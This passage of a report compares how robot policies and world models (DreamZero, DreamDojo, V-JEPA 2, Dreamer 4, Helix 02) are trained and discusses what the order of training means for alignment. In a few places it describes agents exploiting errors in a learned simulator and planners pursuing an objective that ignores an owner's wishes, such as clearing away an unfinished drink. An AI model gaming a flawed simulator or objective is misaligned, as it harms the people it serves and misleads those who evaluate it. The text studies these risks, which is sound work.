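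If a policy works as the equation describes, whether the half-full mug stays on the table depends almost entirely on whether the predicted video leaves it there. This favors the knowledge-first order, because the video predictor largely determines what happens and has had the most pretraining. However, robot recordings continue to train the predictor, and recordings of an operator who always cleared away unfinished drinks would change its predictions.

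DreamZero adds little to Wan, the video model it is built on. The only new components take in joint positions and actions and output actions. The network is trained to remove noise from the video and the actions at the same time, with one squared-error loss covering both. When it is running, it predicts 1.6 seconds ahead and the robot carries out the predicted actions. Real camera images then replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't accumulate. Each prediction took 5.7 seconds to compute in a first version, and engineering work cut this to about 0.15 seconds on the fastest hardware.

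### What DreamZero learned from 500 hours

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation of the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places such as homes, supermarkets and coffee shops. An average episode lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks. They then tested the robot in new places with new objects, on ten tasks from the training data and ten others. Each condition had 80 trials, and the score was the average fraction of a task that the robot completed.

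On the familiar tasks, DreamZero scored 62.2% and the best VLA scored 27.4%. On the new tasks, which included ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5% and the best VLA scored 16.3%. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin (85.7%). The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them partial credit on tasks they never finished.

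Those VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots before training on the 500 hours. Ye and colleagues also tested versions that started from vision-language weights alone, just as DreamZero started from video weights alone. These versions scored close to zero on the familiar tasks and below 1% on the new ones. This result is the most relevant here because it comes close to comparing video and vision-language pretraining with the same robot data.

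This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video, though, because DreamZero has more than four times as many parameters as either VLA. Ye and colleagues call the computing budgets comparable because they matched the batch size and the number of training steps, but each step takes much more computation for a video model. NVIDIA estimates that a video model's training sequences are often about ten times as long. Ye and colleagues also found that larger video models make better policies, so part of DreamZero's lead may come from scale rather than video.

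A repeat of the experiment used a single Franka arm and DROID, a public collection of more than 50,000 demonstrations. On 20 tasks whose verbs don't appear in DROID, DreamZero scored 49% for progress, π0.5 scored 33% and GR00T N1.6 scored 31%. Each task was tried twice, and DreamZero finished 9 of the 40 trials (22.5%), π0.5 finished 3 (7.5%) and GR00T N1.6 finished 5 (12.5%).

These tests are fairly large for the field. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) criticizes real-world evaluations of VLAs for still relying on 25 or fewer trials per condition and almost never reporting confidence intervals. But the team that built DreamZero also ran its tests, chose the tasks and trained the competing models on the team's data.

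DreamZero's advantage also shrank on tasks with plenty of demonstrations. After task-specific training, it did about as well as the VLAs at folding shirts (33 hours of demonstrations) and clearing tables (40 hours), and was clearly better only at packing fruit (12 hours). Three tasks with ten trials each are too few to establish a pattern, but RT-2's pretraining also made no visible difference on tasks it had been trained on.

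### Other ways to get actions out of a video model

Cosmos Policy, another NVIDIA system, starts from a video model with 2 billion parameters and adds no separate action network. It represents the robot's next actions as an extra frame of compressed video, which the model learns to predict along with the real frames. Averaging over that frame recovers the commands. As with RT-2's action tokens, the pretrained weights also produce the movements. Other extra frames hold the robot's joint positions and an estimate of how well the attempt will turn out.

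Video companies have also started to build robot policies. Runway, best known for its video generation tools, announced its first on 30 September 2026. *Praxis-1* presents the policy as a way to use the company's video pretraining to control real robots, with weights that anyone can download. Runway describes the training only briefly, but it follows the usual order. The model first learns from large-scale video how objects behave and how tasks unfold, and is then fine-tuned on a customer's hardware. Runway says the video stage gives the model "a head start on a new embodiment".

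Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026) depart from this pattern in *W2A*, using a video model as a teacher and leaving it out of the finished robot. They first adapt a pretrained video model to robot footage and compress its internal activations to the features that vary most. Then they train a new action network from random weights on two losses. One is the usual flow-matching loss on demonstrated actions, and the other is the error a small add-on makes when reconstructing the teacher's compressed features from the action network's internal activations.

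Because W2A doesn't run a video model, it is about 21 times faster than the WAM its builders compared it with. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 95.9% of trials, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, although its action network was trained only on LIBERO's robot data. A 5-billion-parameter DreamZero with the same restriction succeeded in 88.7%. On CALVIN, W2A completed an average of 4.30 out of five instructions, compared with 0.92 for UniPi. With a real arm, it cleared a table in 63.3% of trials, compared with 26.7% for OpenVLA, an older open VLA. These results again come from the builders' own tests.

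W2A's action network has no training stage devoted only to predicting the world. Its teacher learned about the world first, but the action network acquires some of that knowledge while learning to act. In this respect, its training is more like an infant's than a language model's. Fast-WAM is a milder case because it keeps its pretrained video network and only skips generating the video.

### Comparisons by people who didn't build DreamZero

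In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better Than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed conditions such as lighting, camera position, clutter and wording in two sets of simulated tasks and counted how often each policy still succeeded. The team, mostly from Huawei and separate from W2A's, built none of the main policies it tested. The WAMs included Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, an Ant Group model that predicts video and then actions. DreamZero was too expensive for the team to retrain.

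Two leaderboards do include it. In RoboArena, volunteers compare two policies at a time on real robot arms, using tasks they choose. RoboLab, which NVIDIA runs, has 120 simulated tasks. The table compares the results, with RoboLab's scores as of 13 November 2026.

| Test | Setting | WAM | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | Simulation | LingBot-VA, 74.2% | π0.5, 58.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Simulation | Cosmos Policy, 82.2% | π0.5, 85.7% |
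| RoboArena, April 2026 | Real arms | DreamZero, 1750 points | π0.5, 1622 points |
| RoboLab | Simulation | DreamZero, 25.7% | π0.5, 28.0% |
| RoboLab | Simulation | Praxis-1, 46.2% | BiMind v0.5, 49.2% |

WAMs win twice and VLAs three times. Each of RoboLab's gaps is about 30 successes in 1,200 trials, which could easily be chance. If RoboArena's points follow the usual Elo scale, DreamZero would win about two-thirds of its comparisons with π0.5. However, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a June 2026 review, reports that teams who volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The review found no clear winner across three leaderboards, and attributed π0.5's lasting success partly to the tens of thousands of hours of good robot data used to train it.

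LingBot-VA's win on RoboTwin needs some qualification. It used a slow setting that takes 5.2 seconds to compute each chunk of actions, compared with 0.063 seconds for π0.5. A simulator can pause during that computation, but a real kitchen can keep changing while the robot waits. Zhang and colleagues also had to tune π0.5 for the benchmark themselves, whereas LingBot-VA's developers had already tuned their model.

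Changes to lighting, image noise and clutter hardly affected LingBot-VA, as one might expect of a network trained on a vast amount of messy video. But when the camera was moved, its success rate fell from 92.1% to 28.9%, well below π0.5's 45.6%. Video pretraining seems to help a robot cope with changes in how a scene looks more than with changes in where the camera and the arm are.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that VLAs can be just as robust but need much broader robot training to get there. Cosmos Policy supports this, since it went straight from its video model to demonstrations of the tasks in question, with no general robot training in between, and came within a few points of π0.5. LingBot-VA supports it less well, because it had 16,000 hours of robot data. Learning about motion first may thus save robot data without producing a better robot in the end. (RoboLab's two highest scores,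 86.0% and 57.1%, belong to systems of another type, which it lists as agentic language models.)

### Captions in the training data

Nearly all WAMs learn from captioned video, so they don't test whether the knowledge-first order works without language. A text encoder turns each caption into vectors, and the video network learns to make clips that match them. Wan's encoder belongs to the T5 family of language models, which learned from web text before the video network existed. Ye and colleagues left this encoder unchanged when they trained DreamZero. UniPi, Cosmos Policy and W2A's teacher also start from text-conditioned video models.

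Captions matter for control because an instruction describes what should happen much as a caption describes what happens in a clip. A video model that has learned which clips go with "a hand picks up a mug" can respond to "pick up the mug" before it has seen any robot data. NVIDIA considers this link between words and physical change one of the main reasons to expect WAMs to work, but treats it as a hypothesis because nobody has yet run well-matched comparisons.

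Most WAMs use language only as an input, whereas a VLA's backbone contains a whole language model. DreamZero can't explain what it is about to do or answer a question about the mug, so the only way to find out what it has learned about unfinished drinks is to see which clip it predicts. Captions are also likely to describe what is visible, such as a man carrying plates to a sink, but not why he left the mug behind. Even so, evidence from WAMs is only somewhat more independent of language models than evidence from VLAs.

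### How well the order holds

WAMs with a published recipe are generally trained first on passive prediction of web video and last on robot actions. They follow this order more fully than π0 does. DreamZero has no large action network trained from scratch, and Cosmos Policy has no separate action network at all. OpenWAM does have one, but Yu and colleagues initialised it from resized copies of the pretrained video layers.

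OpenWAM is the clearest case because it has a stage between ordinary video pretraining and action training that teaches the network about robots without teaching it to control one. Yu and colleagues started with the pretrained video model Wan and trained it without action labels on about 14,600 hours of video, mostly of robots (much of it simulated) but also of people. They have published the resulting network, which OpenWAM's notes describe as a model for text-conditioned video prediction with no action training. Researchers can download it to study what a robot policy represented before it learned to act.

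They also measured what each stage contributes, using ten long simulated tasks. With random initial weights, the finished policy succeeded 20.0% of the time. Starting from Wan's weights raised this to 68.4%. Adding the robot video raised it to 97.8%, but they changed the network's attention pattern in the same step, so the video may not account for all of that gain. As with RT-2, skipping the early stages greatly lowers the success rate, though that rate doesn't measure a robot's aims.

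Robot builders again inherited the practice of training on video first, this time from companies that wanted to generate film clips, and they adopted it widely only after others had paid for the pretraining. UniPi is a partial exception, because its developers paid for their own pretraining and chose to start with video even though it wasn't the cheap option. Some builders are moving away from this order now that the field can afford alternatives. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* lists 8 million action samples among the foundation training data for the company's Cosmos 3 model, and Ant Group's LingBot-VA 2.0 also no longer adapts a ready-made video generator.

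DreamZero and similar models predict what will happen next given an instruction. They don't need to predict what would happen if the robot did something else, such as lifting a tray with a mug still on it. To compare possible actions before choosing one, an agent needs a world model that takes an action as input, but web video almost never comes with a record of motor commands.

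## In what order are agents trained when they plan or practise inside a learned simulator?

Some researchers keep the world model separate from whatever chooses the actions. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, write such a model as

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and call it an interactive world model. The state $s_t$ is usually a video frame or a compressed version of one, $a_t$ is the action, and the model draws the next state from the probabilities it assigns. It may predict that a level lift of the tray keeps the tea in the mug and that a sharp tilt spills it, but nothing in the model ranks one outcome above the other.

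An agent can plan with a learned world model by simulating several courses of action and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. It can also practise by doing reinforcement learning inside the model instead of in the real environment. Researchers call this training in imagination, and David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's "World Models" made it popular in 2018. Both planning and practice need a way to score the predicted results, and builders can add this scoring after the world model is trained.

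Data that link actions to their effects are hard to find. Robot recordings include motor commands, but Gao and colleagues note that most show experts at work. A model trained on such recordings may learn that a gripper near a mug always ends up holding it, and predict this even for commands that would miss. Video of people is far more varied but doesn't include motor commands.

### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

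One solution is to infer a latent action, an action-like code that stands for whatever changed between two frames. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, did this at Google DeepMind with 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games. They had no record of which buttons the players pressed. The procedure has four steps:

1. An encoder receives the frames so far and also the next frame, and outputs a vector.
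2. The system replaces this vector with the closest of eight learned vectors, the codes.
3. A decoder receives the earlier frames and the code, but not the next frame, and has to predict that frame.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, the codes and the decoder to reduce the prediction error.

A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The decoder can already get the scenery from the earlier frames, so training favours codes for what can't be predicted from those frames. In a platform game, that is mostly whether the player ran, jumped or stood still.

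A much larger network, the dynamics model, learns at the same time to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded the encoder and decoder and let a person start from a picture and choose the codes. The person doesn't know at first what each code does, but the codes keep their meaning from one picture to another, so Bruce and colleagues compare learning them to learning the buttons on a new controller.

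Another experiment tested whether an agent could use the codes. The frozen encoder assigned a code to each step in videos of expert play in CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly missing from its training data. A policy then learned to predict the expert's code from the current frame. With 200 labelled examples to translate codes into real button presses, this policy scored as well as one trained on the expert's actual actions.

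Latent actions predate Genie, which made them well known. The Genie paper cites work on them from 2019, and *VideoWorld* (2025) describes an earlier method called LAPO that, like Genie, pairs a model that infers the action with one that checks it by predicting the next frame. Genie's contribution was to scale the idea up, though it ran at about one frame a second and could take only 16 frames into account.

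The method works best when one character causes most of the movement. In a video of a kitchen, the picture also changes when the person turns their head or somebody else walks in, and a latent action can encode those changes too. Eight codes are also far too few to represent the movements of a pair of hands.

### DreamDojo's 44,000 hours of human hands

DreamDojo applies latent actions to robots. Gao and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video generator already trained on captioned video, and continued training it on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday activities. Crowd workers recorded nearly all of this video, in homes, shops, schools and factories.

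A separate network with 700 million parameters inferred the latent actions. It follows Genie's steps but outputs 32 continuous numbers instead of one of eight codes. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\hat a \mid f_t, f_{t+1})}\left[\log p(f_{t+1} \mid \hat a, f_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(\hat a \mid f_t, f_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\hat a)\right)$$

where $f_t$ and $f_{t+1}$ are neighbouring frames and $\hat a$ is the latent action. The first term rewards the network for predicting the second frame correctly. The second is a penalty that grows as the latent action carries more information about the particular pair of frames. Together with the small number of dimensions, this discourages the network from copying the second frame into the code. When Gao and colleagues looked up pairs of frames with similar latent actions, they found people and robots making the same movement in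 quite different settings.

Gao and colleagues next adapted the model to the target robot. They reset the first layer of the part that processes actions, then trained the whole network on recordings from that robot with its real commands. A final stage made the model about four times faster, reaching nearly 11 frames a second.

To measure the value of the human video, the experiment varied what the model learned before it trained on a humanoid's recordings. Each version then predicted how the robot would handle objects missing from those recordings. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios, which measure in decibels how closely predicted frames match real ones.

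| Training between web video and robot data | Test based on lab videos | Test based on household-object videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Human video, no actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Human video, latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Human video, hand movements from sensors | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Training a model to predict human video without any actions helped a little on one test and not at all on the other. Latent actions did nearly as well as movements measured with special gloves or a headset. The differences are fractions of a decibel, so this is modest evidence that a model learns less about the effects of actions when it only predicts what comes next. Twelve volunteers who compared videos of unfamiliar scenes preferred the larger DreamDojo model to the plain video generator about 73% of the time, both for its physics and for how well it followed the robot's actions.

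DreamDojo needs other components for planning. In a fruit-packing test, five versions of a robot policy each proposed a movement, DreamDojo predicted the result of each, and a separate value model chose among them. Gao and colleagues had trained the value model to estimate how many steps remained in the current subtask. This method succeeded nearly twice as often as choosing a proposal at random, and with a varied set of policies it improved on the best single policy by 17%.

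The value model therefore supplies the objective, and developers can replace it without retraining the world model. But it measures only progress, so if the operators in its training data always cleared everything away, it would score a predicted video in which the mug is gone as closer to completion, no matter how accurately DreamDojo predicted the tea.

Policies also succeeded more often in DreamDojo's simulator than on the real robot, although the simulator ranked them almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues attribute the inflated success rates to small failures that the model doesn't generate accurately. An agent that optimises against a simulator can learn to exploit such errors.

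### Planning towards a picture with V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, built at Meta, that makes predictions without generating video. The model follows a proposal by Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors. Its encoder turns video into representations, and a second network predicts the representations of hidden parts of the video. Training can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, that a model predicting pixels has to account for.

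The first stage used more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. If $y$ is a clip and $x$ is the same clip with patches removed, training minimises

$$\left\lVert P(\Delta_y, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta_y$ marks where the missing patches are. The vertical bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The target comes from $\bar{E}$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. This arrangement helps prevent a useless solution in which the encoder produces the same output for every video and the predictor is always right.

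This stage used no captions, commands or rewards, so V-JEPA 2 depends less on language models than the robot policies in the last two sections do. Assran and colleagues also connected a language model to V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, but they didn't use the language model in the robot experiments.

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video from the DROID collection. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The predictor receives the current representation, the gripper's state and an action, and learns to predict the next representation. Each action is the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next. The recordings include both successes and failures, but they trained without labels for which were which or what the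 operator was trying to do.

The robot receives its goal as a photograph, which the encoder turns into a representation $z_g$. With $z_k$ for the current camera image and $s_k$ for the current state of the gripper, the robot looks for the actions

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \left\lVert P(a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

The robot searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is most like the goal photograph. It carries out the first action, takes a new picture and repeats the search.

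In one test, the gripper has to move 10 cm to one side. The planner samples random movements, and the predictor estimates the representation that would follow each one. The planner keeps the movements that come closest to $z_g$, samples new ones around them, and repeats this several times. Assran and colleagues plotted the distance to the goal for different horizontal movements in this test. The minimum was at about 5 cm in the correct direction, so the best movement according to the model would have covered only half the distance. This matters little because the robot takes another picture and plans again. In three reaching tests, the error fell with every step, and the gripper finished within 4 cm of its target.

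Assran and colleagues then tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, an open robot policy from 2024 that also accepts goal images, was trained on all of DROID and succeeded in 15%, 0%, 15% and 10% of trials on the same four tasks, respectively. Each task had only ten trials per laboratory, and Octo is no longer a strong competitor. A planner built on an older Cosmos video model took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

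People also helped the robot by supplying two intermediate goal pictures for each pick-and-place task, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and by fixing how long the robot would pursue each goal. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Longer plans are hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

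When the goal is a photograph, the result depends heavily on what the person who takes it includes. If the photograph shows a bare table, removing a mug from the table reduces the distance between the present and the goal. If the photograph includes the mug, removing it increases that distance. The encoder might represent unfinished drinks very well, but the calculation includes no test of whether the drink is finished.

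Its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, appeared in 2026 and represents where things are in an image more accurately. At least one robot policy already uses the new encoder. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) keeps it frozen and uses it to encode generated images, which serve as visual instructions, as input for a world action model.

### Dreamer 4 practises for diamonds

Planning during each task is slow. An agent that has practised inside a learned simulator can act without searching, because training has already built the results of that practice into its policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) showed this with Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it during training. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to collect wood, make tools,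 mine stone and then iron, make better tools, and dig.

Dreamer 4's training has three phases. In the first, it learns to predict video by training on 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had paid people to record for an earlier project, Video PreTraining. One network compresses the frames, and another, with 1.6 billion parameters, predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the players' actions.

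To add tasks in the second phase, Hafner and colleagues marked 20 kinds of event in the recordings, such as obtaining a particular item, and gave each a reward of 1. They inserted tokens that identify the current task and attached small output networks that predict the player's next actions and the reward. The main network continues to learn during this phase, so the rewards can influence its representations.

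Two precautions protect the world model's predictions. The new tokens can draw on everything else in the network, but the parts that predict video can't draw on the new tokens, so the predicted world depends on what the agent does and not directly on its task. Half the footage in this phase shows successful attempts at the tasks, and Hafner and colleagues applied the video loss only to the other, ordinary half to avoid optimistic predictions.

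In the third phase they froze the main network and trained the policy inside it. A practice run starts from a recorded scene. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the reward output scores it. A further output, the value head, estimates how much reward will follow. If an action turns out at least as well as the value head estimated, its state goes into a set $D^+$, and otherwise into $D^-$. The policy then minimises

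$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s_i) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of imagined states. The first term makes disappointing actions less likely and the second makes successful ones more likely. The third penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy that had learned by imitating human players.

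Hafner and colleagues tested the agent for an hour in each of 1,000 new Minecraft worlds, using a fixed list of intermediate tasks to guide it. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the worlds, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A VLA they built from Google's Gemma 3 and trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items and also made the agent faster.

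Even before any practice, a policy that started from the world model did better than one that started from Gemma 3. Hafner and colleagues conclude that predicting video gives a model knowledge that helps it make decisions. But the world model was trained only on Minecraft, while Gemma 3 was trained mainly on other things. The result is therefore stronger evidence for learning to predict the agent's own environment than for learning from video instead of language.

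Hafner and colleagues tested how much of the footage needs action labels by training on all the video but hiding most of the actions. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0% for a model with no action labels to 100% for one with all of them. With labels for 100 hours, or 4% of the footage, the model reached 85% on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%. They also trained a model with labels only from Minecraft's ordinary landscapes. In two other regions of the game, which look very different and appeared in training only as unlabelled video, it reached 76% and 80%.

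This supports the knowledge-first order, since it suggests that a model can learn most of what it knows before it learns what its own actions do. However, the main experiment used the same amount of video throughout, so it shows how few labels are enough but doesn't measure how much the model learned from the unlabelled video.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world models. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. It was predicting what players usually do next, and a simulator that does this is useless for comparing actions.

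### Worlds for SIMA to act in

Dreamer 4's simulator covers one game, whereas DeepMind's Genie 2 and Genie 3 are meant to produce almost any environment on request. Genie 2, from December 2024, turned a single image into a three-dimensional world that lasted up to a minute. Genie 3, from August 2025, builds a world from a text description and lets people move through it in real time, at 24 frames per second, for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*).

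DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It generates sound as well as pictures, and a user can type a change, such as different weather, while the simulation is running. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. This seems to conflict with the "few minutes" claimed for Genie 3, but the comparison may be with the 60-second limit that Google previously set for subscribers. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* still recommends Genie 3 for longer runs.

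These models are hard to place in a training order because DeepMind has disclosed much less about them than about the first Genie. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) reported that the company mentioned only "a large-scale video dataset". It is unclear whether the later models still infer latent actions. Genie 4 also relies on Google's Gemini models to make scenes look realistic and stay coherent, so it isn't evidence about learning from video alone.

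DeepMind's SIMA follows instructions in three-dimensional games, and Engadget reported that the company saw Genie 2 mainly as a tool for training and evaluating agents of this kind. According to The Decoder, Genie 3 generates its world one frame at a time and uses up to a minute of earlier detail, so an agent can respond to what it sees. The agent and the world model are separate networks, and the agent's goal comes from the instruction.

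The newer *SIMA 2* (2025) builds its agent on Gemini, which had learned from text and images before anyone trained it to play games. The agent can work in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds and improve there using only experience it has generated itself. Its memory is short because it has to respond quickly. DeepMind presents the work as a possible route to better robots. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, was open to the idea, but NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* also quotes him as saying that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

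DeepMind has also begun to connect the simulators to robotics. In an experiment described in The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, a Gemini model divided robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them as a rehearsal. The article gives no success rates for real robots.

### Orca's frozen core

Orca, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2026, also learns to predict before its builders add a module for control. It starts from Qwen3.5, a vision-language model already trained on text and images. The Decoder's *China's Orca world model matches specialized robotics systems* describes two kinds of further training. In one, the model predicts how a scene in an uncaptioned video will change, using an abstract representation as V-JEPA 2 does. In the other, it predicts the effect of a change described in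 a sentence, such as somebody closing a microwave.

The Academy then froze this core and trained a new action module on 200 recordings of each task. On five tasks with a two-armed robot, including stacking bowls and scooping sugar, the combined system matched π0.5. The same module performed much worse when attached to the original Qwen3.5 or to V-JEPA 2.1. This suggests that the extra training on how scenes change helped with control, and that neither language nor video pretraining was enough by itself. The Academy ran these tests on its own system, as is usual in this field.

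Orca is only partly a simulator, because its actions are sentences rather than motor commands and its robot module learns by imitation instead of searching through predicted outcomes. Its core is trained first and then frozen, so control training can't change what the core has learned.

### When the objective is a separate part

The knowledge-first order is often clearest in systems like these. A VLA or a WAM learns to act by changing the weights that hold its knowledge, whereas V-JEPA 2's planner can pursue a new goal without changing its weights, given a photograph of that goal. Assran and colleagues chose this order to show that a machine can learn about the world mainly by watching, and then learn to act from a little experience. Their robot's skills are modest, but they show that the order can work without starting from captions or a language model.

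But this separation removes part of what made the order attractive for alignment. Wheaton's argument relied on later training that adjusts the same network that already represents what its trainers want. A planner has no such step. Its goal is set by the photograph or the value model, and knowledge about people affects its choices only if the goal measure uses it. If the measure ignores the owner's wishes, the planner may correctly predict that the owner will come back to find the tea gone and still clear the mug away.

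The separation also has advantages. People can inspect, correct or replace the objective without retraining the world model, and they can look at predicted outcomes before the robot moves. They could also have a vision-language model score those outcomes, which would bring some knowledge of what people want back into the decision.

A learned simulator doesn't require this order either. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3, Dreamer 4's predecessor, also found diamonds in Minecraft, but it learned to predict the game while it was already playing for reward.

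## Which embodied systems do not learn about the world first?

Many robots contain at least one network that, like DreamerV3, learned to act without an earlier stage of training to predict. The most common example is the network that keeps a legged robot upright.

### Walking for a reward

Engineers usually train walking controllers by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where people have written the physics of gravity, friction and contact by hand. The controller starts with random weights, so the simulated robot falls over immediately. Its reward might rise when the robot moves at the requested speed and drop when it falls, and the robot learns to walk after falling a very large number of times. Because no simulation matches a real robot exactly, engineers also use domain randomisation, which means varying friction, weight and other properties during training in the hope that the real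 values lie within the range covered.

The physics stays in the simulator's code. The controller doesn't have to predict anything, and during training its weights come to encode only what helps it earn reward.

Humanoid builders often put a controller like this underneath a pretrained model. Helix 02, from the American company Figure, is a fairly well documented case. In the demonstration in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid spends four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, in 61 separate actions, and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. (The Decoder points out that Figure gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.)

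Helix 02 has three layers, but its announcement explains how Figure trained just one of them, the lowest, System 0. The table's rows for the other two layers come from Figure's *Helix*, which describes a version from a year earlier that controlled only the upper body. Figure may have changed how it trains those two layers since.

| Layer | What it does | Starting point | Control training |
|---|---|---|---|
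| System 2, 7 billion parameters | Interprets the scene and the instruction, 7–9 times a second | An open vision-language model pretrained on internet data | Imitation of about 500 hours of remote operation, together with System 1 |
| System 1, 80 million parameters | Turns sensor data and System 2's output into target positions, 200 times a second | A vision network pretrained in simulation; the rest presumably new | The same |
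| System 0, 10 million parameters | Keeps balance and moves the joints towards the targets, 1,000 times a second | Presumably random weights | Reinforcement learning in simulation, to track over 1,000 hours of human movement |

Joint training of the upper layers passes errors in the predicted movement back through System 1 into System 2, so the vision-language model's weights change too. As is usual for VLAs, the model acquires knowledge before it learns to control movement.

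Figure's System 0 does not learn about the world first. Figure trained it with the single aim of reproducing recorded human movement, instead of separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. It practised in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even if each ran at normal speed, one hour would add up to about 23 years of practice. The method is reinforcement learning, but the aim is close to imitation because the recordings define what counts as moving well.

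System 0 therefore has something like a drive before it has any knowledge, as in evolution. But it has very little intellect. It receives joint positions and the motion of the robot's body but no camera images, so it can't represent a mug or the mug's owner. In the evolutionary story, a creature with drives of its own eventually works out what the process that made it was selecting for, and keeps following its own drives anyway. A walking controller never reaches that understanding. The robot could still fall on somebody, which is a serious but different problem.

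The robot as a whole is harder to classify. People have old drives underneath a newer ability to learn, and hunger can change what a person thinks about. In Helix 02, by contrast, System 2 passes goals to System 1, which passes target positions to System 0, and Figure describes no way for System 0 to change the upper layers' goals. The part that interprets instructions started from a pretrained model, so a reward-trained layer beneath it does little to weaken the comparison with language models.

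### DreamerV3 learns where its reward takes it

DreamerV3 is a more interesting exception, because the reward affects what it knows as well as how it moves. It has three networks: a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor that chooses actions. All three learn from scratch, at the same time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

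1. The actor chooses actions in the real environment, and the system stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on samples from this store.
3. The actor and critic practise on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, which the world model generates from stored starting points.
4. The actor goes back to the environment and gathers more data.

The main part of the world model's loss is

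$$-\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) \;-\; \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the image, $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ records whether the episode continues. The model's state consists of $z_t$, a compressed version of the current input, and $h_t$, a summary of what came before. Two further terms train the model to predict the next $z_t$ and keep it predictable.

The reward appears in the middle term, so training favours representations that help to predict it. The reward also influences training through the data, probably more strongly. The image term treats every part of a picture alike, whether or not it matters for reward, but it covers only pictures the agent has encountered. The actor, which is trained to increase reward, decides where the agent goes and therefore which pictures it encounters.

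Suppose a kitchen robot learned this way, with a reward for a bare table. At first it would knock things about more or less at random, and its world model would learn what happens to glasses when it does. As it improved, more of its data would show plates on their way to the sink. If each episode ended when the table was bare, the data would never show the owner coming back for an unfinished cup of tea, so the world model couldn't learn about that, however well it predicted everything else. A small bonus in the actor's loss for varied behaviour would make the data a little more diverse, but it wouldn't extend the episode.

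DreamerV3 used one set of settings to learn more than 150 tasks, including simulated walking and grasping. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a designed curriculum, whereas Dreamer 4 learned entirely from recordings. Danijar Hafner, its lead developer, told Scientific American that Dreamer lets AI improve "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do," which is also why it makes people worried about alignment uncomfortable.

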